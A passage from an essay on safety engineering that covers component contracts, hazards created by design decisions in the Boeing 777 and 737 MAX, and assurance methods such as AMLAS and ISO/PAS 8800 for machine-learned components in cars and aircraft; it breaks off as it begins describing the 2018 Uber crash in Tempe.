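The result is the weakest assumption that keeps the component safe, meaning that the component is safe in exactly those surroundings that satisfy it. A supplier can therefore state the assumption without anyone having to think of it first, provided that the model can express it.

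Elmqvist and colleagues give a small example that resembles the A320's spoilers. A component is safe as long as at least one of two inputs is 1. If a fault may corrupt the first input, the surroundings must guarantee that the second is 1. To tolerate a fault in either, they must guarantee that both are normally 1. No surroundings can make the component safe if both inputs may be wrong at once. The spoiler software likewise needed at least one of *L* and *W* to be true on the ground, and at Warsaw neither was, although no sensor was faulty. The sensors correctly showed that the shock absorbers were not compressed, so a list of faults limited to corrupted signals would not have included that landing.

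Rushby shows how a tool can bring assumptions to light early in a design. His example is a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults. A distributor sends the same data to two identical controllers, and a checker compares their outputs and signals a fault if they differ. The requirement is that, whenever the checker signals no fault, the output is the one that an ideal controller would have given. Rushby began with no assumptions, and the model checker found four ways for the pair to fail:

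- Both controllers are faulty and produce the same wrong output.
- The distributor sends a wrong value to one controller, and the other controller is faulty in a way that produces a matching output.
- The distributor sends different values to two working controllers, and the outputs happen to be the same.
- The distributor sends the same wrong value to both controllers.

Negating each failure gives an assumption, and Rushby verified that the four assumptions together are sufficient. The first two failures need two faults at once, so he considers them highly improbable. The third is more plausible than it sounds, because the distributor may be no more than a solder joint, and if a bad joint weakens the voltage, one controller may read it as 1 and the other as 0. Rushby removed this failure by changing the design so that the checker compares the inputs too. He thinks the fourth is the one engineers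 need to worry about.

The third failure depended on how Rushby had modelled the controllers. He left their calculation unspecified, so two different inputs could give the same output. With a simple stand-in such as *x* + 1, different inputs would always have given different outputs. The model checker would then have found three failures and proved the pair safe under three assumptions. The proof would have been valid for that model but wrong for many real controllers.

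Rushby describes assumptions and hazards as duals because each assumption that a design needs corresponds to the hazard that the assumption is false. Searching for one is therefore a way of searching for the other. Van Lamsweerde's obstacle analysis uses this principle and doesn't need a formal model. The analysts negate an assumption and ask what could make the negation true, until they reach causes that an expert can judge. In his example, a car releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. The analysts ask what else could speed up the engine and find that the air conditioning can, which makes the assumption very likely to fail on a hot summer day. Applying the same method to *E*₂ would have led the designers to ask how an aircraft could be on a runway with its shock absorbers extended and its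 wheels not turning.

Even with contracts, the assumptions and guarantees of separately designed components may not match. The designers seldom know about each other, and Rushby remarks that a match takes "prescience (or good fortune)". Elmqvist and colleagues allow a safety interface to be empty, because suppliers state only what they know. Rushby explains that the FAA certifies whole aircraft and engines rather than components because accidents often come from unexpected interactions between components. In 2011 he considered it infeasible to guarantee that a property always holds by reasoning from components alone.

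A contract also can't make people keep to its terms. If Airbus had stated that the spoilers needed an approach no more than 23 knots above normal, an engineer could have compared this with Lufthansa's limit of 20 and found a margin of 3 knots. Leyman thinks that margin is too small for a storm, since a single gust can change the wind by more than that. The lower requirements would have been proved sufficient under Airbus's assumption, but flight 2904 would still have arrived 29 knots too fast. The contract would have helped earlier, when somebody had to decide whether 3 knots was enough.

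Even a correct set of contracts covers only the properties that somebody has specified. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby considers a system that fails in operation because of a property its designers never thought of, although they verified every property they required. He suggests that they may have missed it because describing it takes new terms that apply to the assembled system and not to its parts.

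## Hazards created by design decisions

Engineers can pass every requirement down correctly and still build something dangerous, because a part that meets its requirements also does things that no requirement mentions. For example, an infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate. Hawkins and colleagues describe key bounce, a fault in which the pump's software registers one key press as several, so a nurse who enters 10 mL per hour may start an infusion of 100 mL per hour. Overdose is an obvious hazard for any infusion pump, but key bounce is a possible cause only because the designers chose a keypad rather than, say, a dial.

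Hawkins and colleagues cover hazards created by design decisions in their fourth principle: "Hazardous behaviour of the software shall be identified and mitigated." It applies even if every requirement keeps its intent as the design is refined, which their Principle 2 requires. They attribute hazardous behaviour to unforeseen effects of design decisions and to errors that engineers make during development.

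Their example of a development error is a Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept a Scud missile during the first Gulf War. The Scud hit a barracks, killing 28 soldiers and injuring 98. The battery failed partly because its software lost a little precision when it converted a number, and the inaccuracy grew over time. A reviewer could find such an error by comparing the code with what it is supposed to calculate. An unforeseen effect is harder to find this way, because the code may do exactly what its author intended.

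### A failed sensor back in use

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 bound for Kuala Lumpur was climbing out of Perth on autopilot when its nose suddenly rose to about 18 degrees. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), the aircraft climbed almost 5,000 feet in about 45 seconds, and its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The display showed that the aircraft was close to its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time. The captain disconnected the autopilot, and the crew returned to Perth and landed safely.

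The false data came from a unit that measures the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers and six gyroscopes. Its designers had included spare sensors so that airlines could keep flying after one failed and replace the unit when it suited them. Software was supposed to detect a failed sensor and ignore it. ATSB reconstructed what happened instead:

1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but this one gave a high reading. The software stopped using it.
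2. The unit restarted whenever somebody switched the aircraft's electrical system off and on. The maintenance computer still held a record of the failure, but the unit's software did not check that record on start-up, and it no longer recognised accelerometer 5 as failed.
3. In August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed. The software correctly excluded it, but began using accelerometer 5 again.
4. The unit sent false accelerations to the flight computers without marking them as invalid.

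The plan for saving maintenance costs made this sequence possible by allowing a failed accelerometer to stay on board for four years. Boeing told the investigators that airlines decided whether to replace a unit at this stage on economic rather than safety grounds. That was reasonable only if a failed sensor stayed excluded, which was no longer certain after a restart. The 777's crews also lacked a checklist for unreliable airspeed. Boeing provided one for its other aircraft but left it out for the 777 because the spare sensors were supposed to prevent such readings.

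The manufacturers had tested the unit against its original requirements, but no test combined a high reading from one failed accelerometer, a restart and a second failure. Six accelerometers give 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of failures. If each accelerometer can fail to zero or to a high reading, and the unit may or may not restart between the failures, there are 30 × 4 × 2 = 240 sequences. A computer could have tested all of them, but engineers first had to realise that a restart mattered. Earlier failures in service had not exposed the problem either. Two accelerometers had failed in each of four other units without causing false output, because none had failed to a similarly high value.

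The error was in every version of the software, but in version 03 other functions suppressed its effects. Engineers revised those functions for version 04, released in December 1998, to make the unit easier to repair in a workshop. The revision exposed the error again. After the incident, the US regulator ordered airlines to go back to version 03 until the manufacturer had written a corrected version.

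Boeing's engineers had given the flight computer a function that limited the effect of abnormal acceleration values. Later analysis and testing indicated that such values could not occur, so the engineers concluded that the function was unnecessary. Boeing kept it anyway, and it made the upset less severe.

Hawkins and colleagues present the incident as an unforeseen side effect of the software's design. The ATSB calls it a software error, which seems at least as accurate, because the unit was meant to use data only from working sensors and did not. The incident is therefore not a pure case of a danger that appears while every higher-level requirement is met, but it does show how a design decision creates new ways to fail. Any hazard list for an airliner would include an aircraft close to stalling. Nobody analysing the aircraft as a whole could have described this route to that hazard, because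 the description at that level contained no list of failed sensors that a restart could erase.

### Sending requirements back up

A fault-tolerant unit needs a rule for handling its record of failed sensors when it restarts. This rule is a derived requirement because it comes from the decision to tolerate faults rather than from a requirement on the aircraft. DO-178C, the aviation standard for software, requires developers to pass derived requirements to the people responsible for the system, including those who assess its safety. ARP4754B provides for the same feedback when engineers develop systems and their items. The safety analysts decide whether the new requirement could cause or worsen a failure condition, and revise their assessment if it could.

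This feedback is needed because a complete hazard list for the aircraft does not automatically stay complete. A derived requirement can introduce a hazard outside the list, so analysts need to look at the list again. Checking sufficiency can't replace this step. Engineers can check an ordinary requirement against the one above it, but a derived requirement has nothing above it, so the only useful question is whether it could do harm.

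The feedback works only if somebody recognises a design decision and writes it down as a requirement. On the 777, the software lacked a protective check, and engineers can't send a requirement up for review if they never thought of writing it. Hawkins and colleagues found that DO-178C allows developers to report safety issues to the system level but does not explicitly require them to look for new ones. They compared it with IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, for cars, and found that hazard analysis of the software itself was the least discussed part of their principles in all three. The standards imply that safety analysis belongs to the system level and that programmers only have to show that their software meets its requirements.

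The York group's remedy is to repeat the search for hazards at each level of the design. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, provide a template for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anyone using the template has to argue, at every level of the software's design, that no systematic errors were introduced there and that any unanticipated behaviour arising from that level's decisions was eliminated or mitigated. The second claim is hard to support because nobody can list what they failed to anticipate, so in practice the evidence can show only how thoroughly people searched.

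Civil aviation also has analyses that ignore the division into parts. Engineers usually divide an aircraft by function, with braking in one branch and fuel in another, but components from different branches may share a compartment, a power supply or a programmer. ARP4761A includes three kinds of common-cause analysis to deal with this:

- In zonal safety analysis, engineers go through the aircraft one physical area at a time and ask how neighbouring equipment could interfere.
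- In particular risks analysis, they take an event such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre and work out everything it could damage.
- In common mode analysis, they check whether components that the safety argument treats as independent could fail for the same reason.

Concorde is a well-known example of the second kind of risk. In 2000 a piece of a burst tyre struck a Concorde's wing on take-off, a fuel tank ruptured, and the aircraft caught fire and crashed. Rushby (2013) uses Concorde's tyres and tanks in *On Emergent Misbehavior* to show a limit of his own proposals. Strict separation between programs can stop one from corrupting another, but it does nothing about connections through the physical machine.

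Common mode analysis matters because a shared cause can make a double failure much more likely. Suppose each of two channels fails with probability 10⁻⁴ on a flight. If the failures are independent, both channels fail with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, the probability is about 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher. At Warsaw, excess speed was a shared cause that prevented both of the conditions that should have released the spoilers.

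None of these analyses can be finished before the design exists. For example, engineers can't check a wheel bay for components that could endanger each other until someone has decided what goes into it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a harder test of this feedback because Boeing had already listed the relevant hazard and looked at it again when the design changed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, together killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

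Boeing added MCAS because the new model's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air). According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, MCAS moved the stabiliser in manual flight with the flaps retracted when either of two sensors measured an angle of attack above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

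#### How MCAS grew

The regulator set up a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (JATR, 2019), describes how Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where the aircraft's behaviour close to a stall was unacceptable. The panel's chairman writes that MCAS evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

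A stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so it has to move further to push the nose down by the same amount. *From Boeing presentation to Congressional Hearing page 16 of 45*, a slide transcribed on a pilots' forum, gives a limit of 2.5 degrees for each activation. A forum is a weak source, but the figure agrees with the official ones. JATR puts the speed of the movement at 0.27 degrees per second, and NTSB reports that the first activation on the Ethiopian flight lasted nine seconds, so the stabiliser would have moved about 2.4 degrees (0.27 × 9).

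#### What Boeing assessed again

Boeing's hazard assessment already included MCAS moving the stabiliser to its limit without cause. Boeing rated this hazard "major" in normal flight. That grade is for failures that reduce control or add to the crew's work, and it is well below "catastrophic". In March 2016 Boeing decided to change how MCAS worked at low speeds. The NTSB reports that pilots then re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator and that the rating stayed the same.

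JATR found that Boeing had not updated the preliminary system safety assessment to describe MCAS's extension to low speeds, and had not consistently updated its other safety assessments. These findings are compatible with NTSB's account, since engineers can reconsider a rating without revising every document that depends on it. But someone reading the documents later would have found an outdated description of MCAS.

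In simulator tests, Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but they did not simulate a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor. In the accidents, a false reading triggered MCAS, and it also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude shown on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The crews therefore had to recognise the stabiliser's movement amid several warnings.

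Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved only 0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees. JATR found no studies that supported the official guidance behind this assumption, and cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. The first activations in the accidents lasted ten and nine seconds. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but they switched it off only after several activations. That flight is evidence that a crew could cope, but it does not support the assumption that pilots would respond immediately.

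The effects of repeated activations could also add up, because the limit applied to each activation and not to their total. If a crew reversed only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would end each cycle one degree further towards nose-down. On flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few activations. In its summary of its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) lists the reliance on one sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's authority over the stabiliser as separate safety issues.

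JATR also questions a calculation for flight outside the normal range of conditions, where Boeing rated the same kind of failure "hazardous", one grade above "major". A hazardous failure must have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so the system's own failure probability could be as high as 10⁻⁴ (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷). JATR understands the factor of 10⁻³ as a guide for choosing flight tests, not as part of a safety calculation.

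#### What the list could not do

Boeing's hazard list for the 737 MAX included unwanted movement of the stabiliser, which still covered MCAS after it was made more powerful. However, the severity rating for that hazard went out of date. It depended on assumptions about pilots, and whether those assumptions were true depended on the cause of the failure.

This complicates the advice to define hazards without mentioning causes, because analysts need to know the cause to judge how severe the hazard is. A stabiliser that moves by itself on a quiet flight deck is a different problem from one that moves while the control column shakes and the airspeed displays disagree.

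Boeing had chosen to meet the objectives of ARP4754A, the previous edition of the aviation guidelines, so its stated process included feedback from the design to the safety assessment. JATR concludes that nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents sent to the FAA, and that its description was scattered across several of them. The panel believes that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have asked for a special review and discovered that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose. The panel made this judgement in hindsight, but the scattered descriptions would have made it difficult for anyone to see the combined effect of the changes.

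For the redesigned MCAS, the FAA's advisers asked for a clearer connection between the hazard assessments for the aircraft and those for its systems. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), a meeting in September 2019 led Boeing to write a document explaining how these assessments fit together and how a bottom-up failure analysis verifies them.

### New hazards or new causes?

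Supporters of STPA can reply that these cases don't undermine their method, because a design decision creates new causes but seldom new hazards. The 777 came close to stalling and the 737s went out of control, and a short list of abstract hazards would include both conditions. On this view, analysts who repeat the analysis as the design grows will add scenarios under the same list of hazards.

We can use the mapping α from the water tank example to distinguish new causes from new hazards. Let *H* be the set of higher-level states that fall under a listed hazard, and let *s* be a dangerous state of the detailed design. If every route from *s* to a loss passes through a state that α maps into *H*, then *s* is a new cause of a listed hazard. If at least one route avoids all such states, the design has created a new hazard relative to that list.

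| Design decision | Route to the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spare accelerometers on the 777 | False data pitch the aircraft up towards a stall | New cause |
| MCAS relying on one sensor | False data push the nose down until the pilots lose control | New cause |
| Electric valve on the water tank | The casing gives someone a shock while the water level is normal | New hazard |
| TCAS giving pilots instructions | A "descend" advisory leads an aircraft into the ground | New hazard, if the list covers only midair collisions |

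A broader starting point would change the last two results. Analysts who began with the whole aircraft instead of TCAS, and with any loss of life instead of midair collisions, would already have listed crashes into the ground. The owner of the tank could likewise have listed "a person is exposed to a dangerous source of energy". This is why STPA's advice to begin with the whole system and all its losses is good.

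Analysts can always preserve coverage by making the hazards vaguer. At the extreme, they could list a single hazard, "the system is in a state that can lead to a loss". This would cover every later design but would not help engineers work out what to prevent. A useful list has to be more specific, and each specific term can exclude a hazard that a later design creates. STPA's short list of hazards is a compromise between coverage and specificity, and it does not guarantee coverage.

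A more serious objection is Rushby's case of a needed property that nobody thought of because describing it takes new terms. In an earlier version of the same slides, Rushby adds that unforeseen properties of this kind may also be unwanted, which makes them close to unlisted hazards. He compares such failures to phantom traffic jams, in which cars slow down in waves although nothing is blocking the road. A description of one car has no term for a traffic jam. His other examples include network routers that synchronize with each other, a problem nobody would see by testing one router.

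Many of these examples are weaker objections to STPA than they first appear. A description of a car doesn't mention traffic jams, but someone who started from the road network would probably list "journeys take too long" at once. Rushby's problem most affects engineers who build a system up from its components, whereas STPA starts with the whole system and works down.

He also describes a second kind of failure, in which the property is an old one but the interaction is new. Engineers verify that components A and B together provide *P*, and that A and C together provide *Q*:

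A‖B ⊢ *P* and A‖C ⊢ *Q*, but A‖B‖C ⊬ *P*.

The symbol ‖ means that the components run together. *P* fails when A, B and C all run together, because C affects A and B in a way nobody considered. The 737 MAX roughly fits this pattern. A pilot can counter a moving stabiliser with a working trim switch, and can respond to a stall when a warning sounds. But a pilot who has to deal with the stall warning, other alerts and the moving stabiliser all at once may not counter the stabiliser in time. This is a new cause of a listed hazard, so supporters of STPA can accept it without changing their position.

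Rushby's argument is strongest where people do not yet know what they will later consider a loss. He notes that many of the examples from computer networks involve poor performance or unfairness, not outright failure. The designers of an early network could have listed lost messages as unacceptable without considering that a few heavy users might crowd out everyone else. Fairness becomes a concern only when many people share the network. No refinement of the requirement "messages must arrive" leads to this concern, and STPA would also miss it unless a stakeholder identified unfairness as a loss.

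Rushby is cautious about his own idea, suspecting that "emergence" is "more glitter than substance" here and that most such failures are probably just unexpected. He also reports an estimate that the amount of safety-critical code in aircraft and spacecraft doubles every two years, or about a thousandfold in twenty years, while the accident rate has not doubled. If new code regularly created dangers that nobody could describe in advance, accidents should have become much more common. Either such dangers are rare in aviation, or engineers find most of them through testing, experience and repeated analysis.

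These accidents mostly support the STPA view that design decisions create new causes, though Rushby is right that the list of losses can also become incomplete. Engineers can look for new causes by themselves, but they have to take a new kind of loss back to the stakeholders, because only the stakeholders can say what is unacceptable.

### Comparing STPA with older methods

If most new dangers are new causes, it matters in practice which method finds more of them. Leveson and Thomas claim in the *STPA Handbook* that, in comparisons on real systems, STPA has found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, often involving software or no component failure. In a frequently cited 2012 thesis at MIT, where Leveson teaches, Vincent Balgos applied STPA to a hospital blood analyser. He found about 175 causes of accidents, compared with about 75 in the existing failure mode and effects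 analysis.

Sulaman, Beer, Felderer and Höst (2019) found less difference between the two methods. They applied both to a forward collision avoidance system for cars and got broadly similar results. They found more hazards from failed components with failure mode analysis, and more from software errors with STPA. This is roughly what one would expect from the questions each method leads analysts to ask, and it is a reason to use both.

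The totals are hard to interpret. One analyst may write "the sensor gives a wrong value" as a single cause, while another lists four causes for a value that is too high, too low, late or missing. Analysts also differ in skill and prior knowledge of the system, and each study covers only one system, which is too few to separate these effects from those of the method. Longer lists aren't necessarily better, since analysts can fill them with trivial scenarios.

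The totals also don't show how many causes both methods missed. That number can be estimated from the overlap between two lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. Suppose one team finds 40 causes, another finds 50, and 25 are on both lists. If the teams work independently and every cause is equally easy to find, there should be about 40 × 50 / 25 = 80 causes. The teams have found 65 between them, so about 15 are missing. The estimate is probably too low, because some causes are harder to find than others. Two teams using the same diagram of the 777's sensor unit could agree on nearly everything and both overlook the restart.

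## Machine-learned components inside an engineered system

After each accident described so far, investigators could connect the failure to something an engineer had written or left out. For Mars Polar Lander, this was one sentence of a requirement, and adding one line of code corrected the software for the later lander. A learned component's behaviour comes from training on data, so it has no equivalent line to correct.

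To build a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, for example, engineers choose its general structure, collect thousands of images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and run a program that adjusts millions of numerical parameters until the network's answers mostly match the marks. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) contrasts functions inferred from data in this way with functions that programmers code from requirements.

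### Where the chain of requirements stops

Hazard analysis works as before at the levels above a machine-learned component. A car hitting a pedestrian is a loss, and engineers can use the hazards that lead to it to derive a requirement such as "50 metres before a crossing, the component must identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions".

In conventional aviation software, developers refine the requirement on a component into more detailed requirements until a programmer can write code directly from them, and they record the links between successive levels in both directions. For a trained component, this refinement stops at the requirement on the component as a whole.

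| Link | Written software | Trained component |
|---|---|---|
| From the component's requirement to detailed requirements | Engineers write the detailed requirements | Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels |
| From a detailed requirement to code | Specific lines implement it | No known set of parameters implements it |
| From code back to a requirement | Reviewers can question a line that no requirement calls for | Reviewers can't tell what a given parameter is for |
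| From a failed test to its cause | A programmer finds the fault and corrects it | Engineers change the data or the training and try again |
| From a change to its effects | Engineers estimate which functions the changed lines affect | Retraining can alter every parameter |

The third row matters most for hazard analysis. Aviation developers run tests derived from the requirements and look for code that never executes, which is one way to find functions the requirements don't call for. In a neural network, nearly all the parameters can contribute to every answer, so this check reveals very little. Some tools measure which parts of a network become active during testing, but they are only loosely comparable to the aviation check.

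Some links remain, because the training program is ordinary software and a team can record exactly which images it used to train each version of the network. This record doesn't show what any single image contributed to the network's behaviour. Some researchers look for structure inside trained networks, but the methods below don't depend on finding any.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

When engineers have no detailed requirements for the inside of a machine-learned component, they place requirements on the data, on measured performance and on the conditions in which the component may operate. AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York, organises these requirements into a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, mainly for components that engineers train on labelled examples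 before putting them into service.

In stage 1, engineers assign the component safety requirements that don't mention machine learning. The requirement about pedestrians 50 metres ahead comes from this stage. AMLAS doesn't cover the hazard analysis, and the safety case records the correctness of the assigned requirements as an assumption. AMLAS therefore can't fix a gap in the vehicle-level hazard analysis.

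Stage 2 turns those requirements into quantities that engineers can measure. For pedestrians, Hawkins and colleagues require the bounding box, the rectangle that the network draws around a person, to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. They also give example requirements for performance, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and for robustness, such as detecting them in any pose. A component could average 0.93 while missing nearly every wheelchair user, if wheelchair users are rare in the test images.

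Engineers must also analyse the component's outputs for new failure modes and report any they find to the people responsible for the whole system, just as aviation developers report derived requirements.

Stage 3 concerns the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose developers used data in which 93.6% of patients were men. A requirement on the balance between men and women would have exposed the imbalance before training. The team prepares separate data for development, internal testing and final verification, and hides the verification data from the developers so that they can't tune the network to it.

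The argument at this stage is much weaker than the one for the water tank, which gave a guarantee. Under AMLAS, the data requirements only have to make it possible to train a model that meets its safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone can't guarantee that the model will meet them. They also accept that complete data are impossible for most practical systems. In one example, 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations, and every further condition multiplies the total.

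In stage 4, engineers train many candidate models, test them on the internal data, choose one and record why. If images with bright sunlight cause more errors than others, the engineers may go back and collect more of them.

In stage 5, people independent of the developers verify the chosen model, using the hidden data, formal proof or both. Proof is most informative when the inputs have a plain meaning. For example, researchers proved that a neural network version of ACAS Xu, which advises uncrewed aircraft how to steer to avoid collisions, has no inconsistent alerts inside its alerting regions. For camera images, a typical theorem is that the network's answer for one picture stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a theorem is of little use for predicting how the network will perform in rain.

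In Stage 6, the team puts the component into the system. If engineers have verified the component only for daylight, the car must measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The team also keeps a log of the errors it expects and designs the rest of the system to tolerate them. For example, a tracker might ignore a pedestrian's disappearance for a few frames, because people don't suddenly vanish.

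### Standards for cars and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It does not cover hazard analysis, which stays at the vehicle level. According to its introduction, no detailed list of requirements could ensure an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Manufacturers have to build a safety argument for each project instead.

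Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists the links that engineers must still record. They trace each refined safety requirement to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of poor performance, and each dataset requirement to a safety requirement. If the component meets its requirements only in some conditions, they report this to the team responsible for the larger system. The recorded chain extends further down than in the table above, to the dataset, but engineers have to rely on testing instead of a link from the dataset to the parameters.

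A publicly available specification (PAS) ranks below a full international standard. ISO marked this one for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026, it registered two projects for a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. Later parts are to cover particular methods such as machine learning, so a finished replacement is probably years away.

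The European aviation regulator, EASA, uses the term "learning assurance" for planned checks on the data, the training and the resulting model. These checks replace tracing code to requirements. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's concept paper as the agency's first usable guidance for Level 1 applications, in which the component assists a human. EASA has published the final report of a two-year research project on how manufacturers could demonstrate learning assurance.

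The corresponding industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, has worked on the problem since 2019. It first published a statement of concerns about the gap in current certification, then a taxonomy. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's website had given the end of December 2026. The later date now looks more realistic, because EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still lists ED-324 as under development. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report on research that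 ended in 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify machine-learned components.

### From missed stop signs to training images

Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a component that detects road signs. The example is illustrative and leaves out much that a real project would need, but it includes enough numbers to test whether each level supports the one above.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
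| Vehicle | Miss no more than a permitted number of stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Component | Detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which it is within 80 metres |
| | Report no stop sign where there is none, apparently in at least 99% of frames |
| | Place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in the listed weather, light and states of the sign |
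| Data | Include equal numbers of every UK road sign, in each viable combination of those conditions |

The first component requirement does not determine how many signs the car misses. One component might detect every sign in 95% of its frames, which is harmless if the car needs only a few good frames. Another might detect 19 of every 20 signs in all of their frames and the twentieth in none. Both meet the requirement if each sign appears in about the same number of frames. If a car passes 50 stop signs in 1,000 miles, the second component will miss two or three of them. Hawkins explains that the designer can specify how many frames each sign must be detected in, but the requirement does not include the words "for each sign".

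The next step down leaves a gap, because a detector can meet the requirement on the model, a mean average precision of 0.90, and still find signs in only 90% of frames, not 95%. Mean average precision combines recall, the share of real signs that a detector finds, with precision, the share of its detections that are correct. For a single type of sign, it is the area under a graph of precision against recall. Suppose a detector never reports a false sign but can't find 10% of the real ones at any setting. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, where the graph stops, so the area is 1 × 0.90 = 0.90. Hawkins says engineers must justify the threshold of 0.90 against the three component requirements. On this calculation, they would need a higher threshold or a separate requirement on recall.

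The team used about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign, and removed signs that do not apply in the UK. The listed conditions are four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage. That makes 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 for all 43 classes. Even if many combinations are not viable, 52,000 images can't cover them well, and real images of heavy rain were scarce. The team therefore added synthetic rain, fog and glare. Caution signs for particular kinds of wildlife were also rare, so the team merged them into one class. This balanced the classes but did not provide equal numbers of every sign.

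To save time, the engineers started with a network from an autonomous truck and trained it further. Some of the component's behaviour may therefore come from images that another team collected for another vehicle, and the example includes no check of those images against the new data requirements.

In verification, the selected model kept a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. It was meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. But the haze level measures how strongly software altered the image, so someone still has to work out what visibility 0.5 corresponds to and how well drivers spot stop signs in the same fog. Hawkins suggests the findings could lead the vehicle team to permit operation only up to a certain level of fog.

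Coverage is the best supported of the three properties. The component outputs only boxes and labels, so it can contribute to an accident only through a sign that is missing, invented, misplaced, mislabelled or reported too late. Engineers can go through that short list without knowing the component's parameters. This method would not work for a general-purpose model with no fixed function. The evidence for sufficiency is incomplete, for the reasons above. Exhaustiveness has the least support, because analysts can search for causes only by thinking of conditions outside the component, and the simplified list of conditions used here includes rain and fog but not snow.

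### SMIRK

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS in full to SMIRK, an emergency braking system they built. SMIRK uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians and runs in an industrial driving simulator. They deliberately limited it to a minimal range of operating conditions, but the safety case still contained 34 separate pieces of evidence. They published the whole safety case with the software, and believe theirs is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its developers.

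SMIRK could fail to brake for a pedestrian. It could also brake hard for something else, and a following car could then hit it from behind. To avoid this, the network has to learn from negative examples, which are images without pedestrians. Borg and colleagues made their training images in the simulator and found that this especially limits the validity of the negative examples. A simulator contains only the objects that somebody has modelled, whereas a real street may have a statue, a poster of a person or a coat on a hanger.

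Their evidence thus supports sufficiency within the simulator and the permitted conditions, and they claim no more than that. It can't support exhaustiveness for unnecessary braking on a real road, since the test images lack most of the objects that might cause such braking. SMIRK also checks for images that differ too much from its training data, which can catch some causes that nobody listed, although a poster of a person may resemble the training data too closely to be flagged.

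Borg and colleagues used a formula to score candidate models and choose among them, and found that it encodes essential trade-offs. If the formula penalises false alarms heavily, it may give a higher score to a model that misses more pedestrians. It is in effect a derived requirement, and safety analysts should review it as one. The team tested the whole braking system as well as the network, because many safety violations do not show up in tests of the network alone.

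### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving with an operator in the driver's seat, and the road was dry and lit, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

Smart Cities Dive reports NTSB's finding that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but changed its classification of her several times. *Blind Spot*, another summary of the findings, describes what the rest of the software did:

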